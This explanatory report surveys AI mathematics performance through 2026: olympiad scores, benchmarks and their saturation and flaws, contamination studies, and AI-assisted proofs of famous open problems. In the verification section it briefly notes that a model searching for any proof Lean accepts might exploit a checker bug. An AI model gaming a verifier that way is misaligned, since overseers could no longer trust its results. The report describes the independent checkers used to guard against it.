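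In 2026, seven of the 666 contestants had perfect scores of 42, and the cutoff for a gold medal was 29. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* shows that three of the seven were from China. The MAA lists two from the United States, and the British Mathematical Olympiad lists one from the United Kingdom. Five students had perfect scores in 2025. Only one did in 2024, according to Peng's *China loses maths Olympiad to US*.

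### A worked example: Problem 1 of 2026

Problem 1 uses only school arithmetic, but it requires a proof that covers every possible case. Evan Chen (2026), in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, gives the wording and a solution. A blackboard holds 2026 whole numbers greater than 1, some of which may be equal. A move takes two numbers m and n from different places on the board, both greater than 1, and replaces them with

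gcd(m, n) and lcm(m, n) ÷ gcd(m, n).

Here gcd is the greatest common divisor and lcm is the least common multiple. The moves continue for as long as possible. Contestants must prove that the process always ends with exactly one number M greater than 1, and that M does not depend on the choice of moves.

On a board with just 12 and 18, the gcd is 6 and the lcm is 36, so the move replaces them with 6 and 36 ÷ 6 = 6. The gcd and lcm of 6 and 6 are both 6, so the next move leaves 6 and 1. No further move is possible, and M = 6.

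M is not always the gcd of the starting numbers. For example, a board with 4 and 8 goes to 4 and 2, then to 2 and 2, and finally to 2 and 1. Here M is 2, but the gcd of 4 and 8 is 4.

The product of the two new numbers is lcm(m, n), which equals mn ÷ gcd(m, n). If m and n have a common factor greater than 1, the product of all the numbers on the board therefore falls. Otherwise, the product stays the same, but one of the new numbers is 1, which no later move can use. The process must end because the product can fall only finitely many times and the board has room for only 2026 ones. It stops only when fewer than two numbers greater than 1 remain, and at least one always remains because the lcm of two numbers greater than 1 is greater than 1.

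Writing each number as a product of primes and tracking the exponents gives M. The table does this for 12 = 2² × 3 and 18 = 2 × 3².

| Numbers on the board | Exponents of 2 | Exponents of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 18 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| 6, 6 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 6, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Suppose a prime has exponent x in one number and y in the other, with x no larger than y. Its exponent in the gcd is the smaller one, x, and its exponent in the lcm is the larger one, y. Dividing the lcm by the gcd subtracts the exponents, so the move turns x and y into x and y − x. A whole number divides both x and y exactly when it divides both x and y − x, so the gcd of the exponents is an invariant, meaning that the move never changes it.

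At the end, every number except M is 1, which has exponent 0 for every prime. For each prime, the gcd of the exponents is then the exponent in M. This gcd has not changed since the start, so the starting numbers alone determine M. For 4 = 2² and 8 = 2³, the gcd of 2 and 3 is 1, so M = 2¹ = 2.

All six British contestants earned full marks on this problem. The proof is short once the solver thinks of comparing exponents, and a grader can check it in minutes.

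### Where weaker models failed

Perfect scores cannot show which of the strongest models is best, but the same six problems still distinguish between weaker ones. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) tested five models in their developers' coding agents and in AutoFyn, the team's own scaffold. In AutoFyn, a coordinating model assigns work to specialized agents and starts each round with only its saved notes. The scaffold tests proofs by searching small cases for counterexamples and checking algebra with software, which can expose errors but cannot establish that a proof is correct.

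The graders gave 7 points only for a complete argument and 0 if any essential step lacked a proof. A different model from the one that wrote the proof audited each run, and three former olympiad medallists reviewed the audits. The scores for the three weaker models are averages of three runs.

| Model | Score in company's agent | Score in AutoFyn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 |
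| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 |

AutoFyn raised all three weaker models from below the gold boundary to above it. Hasan and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the improvement, and the scaffolds differed in running time, tools and access to outside information. None of the 18 runs by these models solved Problem 3, which limited them to about 35 points. Claude Opus 4.8 almost reached that limit, so AutoFyn helped it solve the problems within its range but not Problem 3, the hardest.

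Problem 3 is a game about dividing a stick of length 1. Liu Bang marks up to n points on it, and then Xiang Yu marks up to n more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns choosing pieces, starting with Liu Bang. Contestants must find the greatest total length that Liu Bang can guarantee. With one mark each, the answer is 2/3. Liu Bang marks a point one third of the way along, and no cut by Xiang Yu can reduce Liu Bang's share below 2/3. In general, Liu Bang should divide the stick in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 and so on up to 2ⁿ, which guarantees 2ⁿ ÷ (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1).

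A solver could guess the formula from small cases, but a proof must also show that Xiang Yu has a good reply to every possible division. Chen gives a stick divided into five pieces on which every version of one tempting strategy fails. In that strategy, Xiang Yu keeps cutting the longest piece, either in half or so that one part matches the second-longest. Students found the problem hard too, and only one of the six on the British team solved it.

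Openly available models have also reached full marks with a scaffold. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored the full 42 points using a scaffold that divides the work into solving, reviewing and verifying.

### Mathematicians' objections

In 2025 Riehl objected that comparisons with students were unfair because many systems generate several solutions and submit the one they rate highest. This is like letting several students work separately and hand in only the best script. The objection largely doesn't apply to Claude Opus 5, because all four of its proofs for each problem passed, so it didn't need to choose among them. But 24 proofs are a small sample. A model that succeeded on 88% of its attempts would pass all 24 about once in 20 times, but with one attempt per problem it would get a perfect score less than half the time. The objection still applies to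 RedNote's system, which repeatedly revised its proofs before submitting them.

Computing power is a separate source of unfairness, because a time limit does not restrict how much work a company's machines do in parallel. Some of the 2026 results needed surprisingly little. Claude Opus 5's token limit allowed at most about 1.5 million tokens for a set of six proofs, not counting the repeated attempt, while Nvidia's system used 707 million to find its six. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, a post by a company that makes coding software, reports a run in which DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points for 12 cents. The proofs were graded blind. Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much, or roughly $17. Gold-level scores therefore no longer require enormous budgets, but the contest is still unequal. Even 256,000 tokens is about as much text as a long novel, far more than a student could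 write in an exam. According to DataNorth, RedNote had promised a technical report on its model but had not published it by 17 August.

Some mathematicians and critics object that the olympiad tests school-level mathematics, a limitation that higher scores cannot resolve. Riehl pointed out that a research problem can take nine years instead of nine hours, and quoted the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who said he arrived at Cambridge with an olympiad gold medal but "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, similarly argued that olympiad skills are sometimes useful in original mathematics but are far from the most important ones.

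The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Willison (2025), listed long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data among the obstacles to AI doing mathematical research. He thought some or all of them might soon be overcome. Evidence of that would have to come from research problems rather than olympiad medals.

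## Question-and-answer benchmarks and what they measure

In a question-and-answer benchmark, a program marks each final answer right or wrong. The test is easy to repeat with every new model, so it allows more frequent comparisons than a yearly olympiad. But a model can score well without reasoning, by recalling answers or using shortcuts, and a faulty answer key can lower its score.

### From school arithmetic to research mathematics

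OpenAI released GSM8K in 2021. It contains 8,500 word problems that need only school arithmetic, and GPT-4 answered 92% of them correctly in 2023. Models took a little longer to reach similar scores on MATH, a set of 12,500 school-competition problems from the same year. In 2024, o1 scored about 95% on a sample of them. Researchers then relied on the AIME, which has new problems every year, but GPT-5 scored about 95% on the 2025 exams.

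GPQA uses multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, whereas earlier benchmarks drew on school contests. Experts in the relevant field answered only about 65% of them correctly. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called it clearly saturated by May 2026. Humanity's Last Exam has held up better. According to noze's launch commentary, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra still came last on it in a September 2026 comparison with other leading models.

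| Benchmark | Content | Released | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | 2021 | About 2023 |
| MATH | School-competition problems | 2021 | About 2024 |
| AIME | Yearly contest with numerical answers | New each year | About 2025 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 2023 | By early 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard questions in over 100 subjects | 2025 | Still separated models in September 2026 |
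| FrontierMath | Advanced and research-level mathematics | 2024; hardest tier 2025 | Hardest tier in September 2026 |

The HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* observes that new benchmarks are less and less likely to last a year. When the article appeared, the best score on FrontierMath was 50%, and the benchmark's makers expected it to last another year or two. Models saturated its hardest part about six months after the release of the model that scored 50%.

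### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians and published it in November 2024. All the problems were new, and almost all remain private. The first 300 were divided into three tiers. Tier 1 is about as hard as difficult undergraduate work or an olympiad, Tier 2 is at graduate level, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems of an early doctorate. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems at launch. The mathematician Terence Tao, who saw some of the research-level problems, thought Tier 3 might hold AI up for several years.

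In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author spent a few weeks on a small research question and turned the result into a problem whose answer a program could check.

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can think at length and run Python code before submitting a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. It has a hard limit of a million tokens, and once it reaches 660,000 it must submit in its next message. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns nothing.

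Marking by program is quick and consistent, but the program does not check a proof. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved only three of its problems, and those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no earlier model had solved. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, it had apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. The rules allow models to look up papers, but an answer found this way is weaker evidence of how well a model can work something out for itself.

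In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in Tier 4. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to Pantone's own.

The table shows how scores on Tier 4 rose. Version 1 is the original set and version 2 the corrected one.

| Model | Released | Version | Score |
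|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at Tier 4's launch | By July 2025 | 1 | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 1 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 1 | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 | About 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 2 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 2 | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 2 | 98% |

OpenAI reported Astra's 98% itself, in *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI also considers Tier 4 saturated, because models have now solved every problem in it at least once.

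### Who paid for the test, and who has seen it

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. As of March 2026, the company had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with solutions. Epoch AI withheld the remaining Tier 1–3 solutions and the other 20 Tier 4 problems and their solutions.

The arrangement may give OpenAI an advantage over Anthropic and Google, but the withheld part of the benchmark offers a way to check. If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, they should do worse on that part. GPT-5.4 Pro scored lower on the withheld part of Tiers 1–3 than on the rest (42% against 52%), but higher on the withheld part of Tier 4 (55% against 25%). Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro had shown no sign of an advantage on Tier 4 either, since five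 of the eight problems it solved across two runs were in the withheld part, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. These results make large-scale memorization of Tier 4 unlikely for both models, though the samples are too small to exclude a modest effect.

### The June 2026 correction

The answer key was a bigger problem than the funding. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed two problems in Tier 4. In one of them only the grader was wrong, and regrading gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

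OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its models, according to 量子位. Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 search for suspect problems, which mathematicians then checked. By May the models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark. The new version of 12 June corrected 135 of the 350 problems and dropped 12, so 147 (42%) had been faulty. In Tier 4 alone, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and dropped seven.

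Scores from before and after the correction don't belong on the same trend line, because the correction alone can change a score. Suppose the old key had the wrong answer for all 19 faulty problems in Tier 4. Someone who solved every problem correctly would then have scored 31 out of 50, or 62%, on the old version and 100% on the new one. The real distortion was probably smaller, because some errors may not have changed the expected answer.

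Still, the correction can't explain most of the rise. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems in its standard run. Even with all 12 corrected problems added, it would have solved at most 18 of the 41 private problems in the new version, or 44%, compared with 88% for Claude Fable 5.

The faulty key also casts doubt on an earlier estimate of what models could do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that, by October 2025, models had collectively solved 57% of the benchmark at least once. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each of ten problems it had not solved, and it solved none. This suggested that no number of retries would get the models of the time beyond about 70%. Some of those problems were probably out of reach only because the expected answer was wrong.

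### How much a small difference means

Two of the 43 remaining problems in Tier 4 are public, so models take a test of 41. A model that gets 36 right scores 87.8%. If the 41 problems are a sample of all the problems of this kind, the standard error of that score is

√(0.878 × 0.122 ÷ 41) ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 percentage points. A rough 95% range runs from 78% to 98%.

A second model with 34 right scores 82.9%, which is 5 points lower, but the standard error of the difference is almost 8 points. That calculation treats the scores as independent, even though both models faced the same problems. A fairer comparison uses only the problems that exactly one model solved. In the best case for the first model, there are two of these and it solved both. If the models were equally good, one or the other would still win both half the time by chance, so a two-problem lead is no basis for ranking them.

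For the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, the better model would have to solve at least six problems that the other missed, and miss none that the other solved. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a gap of about five problems, which falls just short even if every difference favored Fable 5. Fable 5's score on the 285 private problems in Tiers 1–3 is more precise, at 87% with a standard error of about 2 points.

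Results also change from run to run. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of its two runs on Tier 4, but not the same six. 量子位 gives Fable 5 a score of 90.2%, while Epoch AI's test gave 88%, a difference of one problem.

### One number for many benchmarks

Since each benchmark is useful for only a year or two, no single one can track progress from 2023 to 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many of them into one scale. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and assumes that

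expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

The number a describes how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Fitting the model means finding the values of C, D and a that best reproduce a large table of scores.

A small example shows how this connects models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If a is 1 and an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, an old model that scores 27% on it has a capability of about −1, and a newer one that scores 88% has a capability of about 2. The newer model scores only 27% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is about 3. A third model scores 88% on the hard benchmark, which puts its capability at about 5. It was never tested on the easy benchmark, but the formula predicts that it would score over 99%.

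Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the scale for convenience, setting GPT-5 at 150. In its analysis of data from 1 September 2026, the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year, while the best models without reasoning had gained 6. The reasoning trend is based on 13 models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the non-reasoning trend on ten, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Extending the reasoning trend to 10 September gives a score of 165.6, and GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166.

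The index is suitable for detecting changes in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested the method on simulated data and found that it reliably detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. The break in late 2024 is therefore good evidence that reasoning models changed how fast benchmark scores improve.

It is much weaker evidence about how fast ability grows, because the formula determines the size of a point. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the index to IQ. Both put people or models in a plausible order, but neither guarantees that equal steps in the number are equal steps in ability. Other curves could fit the scores equally well and space the models differently. The essay treats this as a minor issue for the broad trend and the benchmarks themselves as a bigger concern.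 People design new tests to separate the models available at the time, and the formula assumes that scores on every test rise with ability along a curve of the same basic shape. If newer tests behave differently, the index could bend when AI progress is steady, or stay straight when progress has sped up.

A linear rise in the index is also compatible with exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can handle. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* notes that the index correlated closely with the logarithm of this length, called the time horizon. If 14 points meant a fourfold increase in task length, a steady gain of 14 points a year would take models from one-hour tasks to four-hour tasks after one year and 16-hour tasks after two. Linear growth in the index therefore doesn't imply slow progress, and finding out whether useful work is accelerating requires measuring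 that work directly.

A model's overall score also doesn't show how its performance varies between subjects. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026, Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower overall score than Astra, 164 to 166, but a higher software engineering score, 167 to 164.

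### Do high scores come from memory?

In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), Deveci and Ataman attribute saturation to better models and, probably, to test data that ended up in training. These causes are hard to tell apart from a score alone. In *MathArena* (2025), Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues separated them by testing models on contests held after their training.

One study compared models' results on the 2024 AIME, which was already online, with their results on the 2025 contest, and used human contestants' scores to adjust for difficulty. Most models did better on the 2024 problems than this comparison predicted, often by 10 to 20 percentage points. This is strong evidence of contamination and a good reason to distrust 2024 AIME scores from models trained after that contest. But the best models also did well on the new contests, so memorization explained only part of their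 success.

Another approach is to change familiar questions slightly. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), a team at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates for *GSM-Symbolic* and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested scored somewhat lower on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

Adding an irrelevant remark to a question had a larger effect. In one question Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Remarks like this cut accuracy by up to 65 percentage points. The accuracy of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell by about 17 points to 77%. The Apple team concluded that the models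 imitate reasoning steps from their training data and don't really reason.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov disputed the first result in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025). They argued that chance could explain much of the variation, and that the new versions often contained larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder. A model that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of 3 points on 100 questions, so a drop of a few points in a single model is weak evidence of a real decline. Chance doesn't explain the kiwi result, where the drops were too large to be noise. School problems rarely include useless facts, though, so a reader may reasonably assume that each one matters. Even so, a model that loses 17 points when an irrelevant remark is added is not reliable, whether or not its process counts as reasoning.

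### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A year later another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

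Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Both kinds failed completely beyond a certain size. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the test design had produced some of the failures. With 15 discs, a full answer has 32,767 moves and would not fit within the models' output limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the models lost marks for not solving them. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote one that worked.

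The objection about river crossings is decisive for those puzzles. The objection about length is only partly right, because some models already failed at ten discs, where the 1,023 moves take perhaps 10,000 tokens, well below the limit of 64,000. Small slips are a more likely explanation for those failures. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete 1,023 moves without an error only 36% of the time. So the experiment shows a real weakness in carrying out long procedures without running code. It is a poor test of whether a model understands the procedure, and the weakness matters less for an agent that can run code.

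### Tests with new problems in 2026

Benchmarks can avoid contamination by using questions whose answers nobody has published. The First Proof project collects problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but never posted online. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven out of ten right in the second batch. The models had to write proofs, which thirty expert referees reviewed without knowing who had written them. Ten problems are too few for a precise score, but models that only recalled published solutions could not have done this well.

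Answers to unsolved problems cannot leak, because nobody has them yet. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 for *FrontierMath Erdős*. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them within a fixed budget, and four other models resolved none. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), AI systems and mathematicians had solved 17 between them by 29 October, most of them outside the benchmark's own runs. Future models may train on those solutions, so Epoch AI can exclude the 17 solved problems and compare all models on the rest.

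Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that recall is a matter of degree. At one extreme, a model reproduces a solution that is already in the literature. Towards the other, it combines known results in a new way, which is how mathematicians do much of their own research. A test can rule out reproduced solutions, but it takes an expert to judge how much of a new proof is a new idea.

Memory may matter more in some fields than in others. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen the older flaws in training, so it built a new version from flaws dated June to August 2026. Astra scored 39% on that version, according to noze. The new flaws may be harder, so the 61-point gap does not measure memorization, but the perfect score overstated how well the model handles unfamiliar flaws.

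### Which failures remain

Many of the failures that critics pointed to in 2024 and 2025 have shrunk or disappeared. Leading models no longer struggle with graduate-level science questions or research-level problems that have a short answer. On SimpleBench, a set of everyday trick questions, they now score close to the human average. They also keep track of more material. Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80% on a test of following connections through a very long text, while earlier models had scored below 40%.

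Models still made careless errors in May 2026, when Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly got one ambiguous GSM8K question wrong. Some models also advised walking to a nearby carwash to get a car cleaned. These errors resemble human ones and are getting harder to find.

Vision was a more practical weakness. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual, and asked which step each part first appears in. The best models were right about 40% of the time. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that by October models had become much better at a related task, spotting mistakes in furniture assembly.

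Some scores still depend heavily on the scaffold. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, Astra scored 99.9% in one setup and 63% in another, according to noze.

An ordinary score also does not show how often a model guesses. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The rate ranges from 0% for a model that declines every question it would otherwise get wrong to 100% for one that always guesses.

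How often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer can matter more to a user than a few points of accuracy. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. One guesses on 60% of the rest and gets all 240 wrong, so 29% of its answers are false. The other guesses on 5% and gets all 20 wrong, so only about 3% of its answers are false. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would give both models 60%.

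## Proofs of unsolved mathematical problems

A proof of an unsolved problem is better evidence of mathematical ability than a benchmark score, because a model cannot recall a solution that nobody has found. But a proof alone is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. If a model could solve 1% of open problems and a company tried it on 1,000 of them, the company could announce about ten successes without mentioning the roughly 990 failures. Experts may also choose the problem, suggest a method and steer the model away from dead ends, in which case they deserve part of the credit.

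### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The same function equals a product with one factor for each prime number, so it carries information about how the primes are spread out. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers and study its zeros, the inputs at which it equals 0. Some zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this would give the best possible bound on how far the count of primes strays from its expected value.

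The logarithmic integral, a smooth formula, estimates the number of primes up to x. Each zero adds a wave to the error in this estimate, and a zero with real part b adds a wave that grows roughly like xᵇ. The zeros are symmetric about 1/2, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, and the error would grow faster. If every zero has real part 1/2, the error stays below √x × ln x ÷ (8π) for all but small x. There are 78,498 primes below a million and the formula gives about 78,628, so the error is about 130, while the bound is about 550. Counting the primes confirms the bound in this case, but a proof is needed to cover every x.

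Anthropic had already asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis once, in August 2026, and it failed but produced a lesser result. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Claude raised a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. The old figure matches the previous record for the share of zeros proved to lie on the line. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

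The successful proof is based on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a similar problem about polynomials instead of whole numbers. Stepanov limited the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most ten solutions. Stepanov's method uses differentiation to get repeated zeros, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation.

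According to Alpöge's announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge combined two very different ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right analogous situation for the real problem. Claude then supplied much of the technical argument and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". One of its suggestions was to replace the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations on highly symmetric functions. For a weighted count of primes up to X, the chain has about √X links, or about 1,000 when X is a million.

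The timeline that Mowshowitz summarizes begins on 6 October, with an OpenAI result that used a related determinant, and ends on 16 November. The proof therefore took about six weeks. It needed an expert's plan, a rival company's published idea and a model with a wider technical range than the expert's. Nobody has tested how much each of these contributed. The August failure doesn't answer that question, because Claude did not yet have OpenAI's result to build on.

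### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published no conventional paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, which is too much for anyone to referee by reading. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. They had checked four things:

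1. The statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar-looking one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the export.

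The last point matters because a bug in Lean itself could let a false proof through, and a model searching for anything Lean accepts might find such a proof. Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. The checkers also worked on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the source could not interfere with them.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks on the university's servers. The code proves five theorems, which cover the original hypothesis and a generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions. The generalized version gives similar control over primes in regular sequences, such as those ending in 7. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein reports that all five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separately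 written checker accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems rely on. Rubinstein used Anthropic's Claude Code to run his checks, as did Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who logged his in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checkers determine whether the proof passes, and anyone can run them without Claude, so using Claude Code here is less circular than it may seem.

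On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It proves the same five statements, and six checkers accepted it.

### Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. AI has also produced results on two others, and both led to disputes about credit.

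The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The question is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an internal model had proved that the speed can become infinite, with a proof certified in Lean. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged the company took up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, on the same day as the Riemann proof.

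Yang–Mills theory is the basis of physicists' account of the strong nuclear force. They can calculate with it by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points, which makes every quantity finite. The existence question asks whether the results settle down to a consistent theory as the grid spacing shrinks to zero. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that they do for the pure theory, which has force carriers but no matter, in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues, writing for the committee in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests.

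This is half of the prize problem. The other half is to prove the mass gap, meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. That half was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

Lean can't resolve either dispute. It checks whether the steps are valid, and has no way of telling where the ideas came from.

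### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December Anthropic posted a counterexample to a decades-old conjecture about operators, which are rules that turn one vector into another while respecting addition and scaling. In a space with finitely many complex dimensions, every operator has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector that the operator simply multiplies by a number. The line through that vector is an invariant subspace, because the operator never moves a vector off the line.

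Infinitely many dimensions allow operators with no eigenvector at all. One example shifts a sequence along and puts a zero in front:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) → (0, x₁, x₂, …)

Even this operator has an invariant subspace, the set of all sequences that begin with 0, because it maps each of them to another sequence that begins with 0. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the entire space. A bounded operator can't stretch vectors by more than some fixed factor, and a closed subspace contains its own limits.

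Claude solved the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and proof checkers accepted a formal version. The paper containing the proof, signed by Claude, is five pages long, and a specialist can simply read it, unlike the Riemann proof.

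### How often AI succeeds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that selection can't explain away the Riemann proof, because for decades people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. With earlier results, one could ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. His argument is a good answer to the charge that companies choose their examples afterwards, though one success on a named problem doesn't establish a success rate.

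The Millennium list at least has a fixed length. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) recalls that the institute announced it in Paris in 2000. Grigori Perelman solved one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, long before reasoning models existed. AI helped to settle two and a half of the remaining six between September and November 2026. Besides the mass gap, three were still open in late November:

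- P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve
- the Hodge conjecture, which concerns the shapes defined by polynomial equations
- the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which concerns the rational solutions of certain cubic equations

OpenAI has partial results on the last two, according to a Yam News report from that month.

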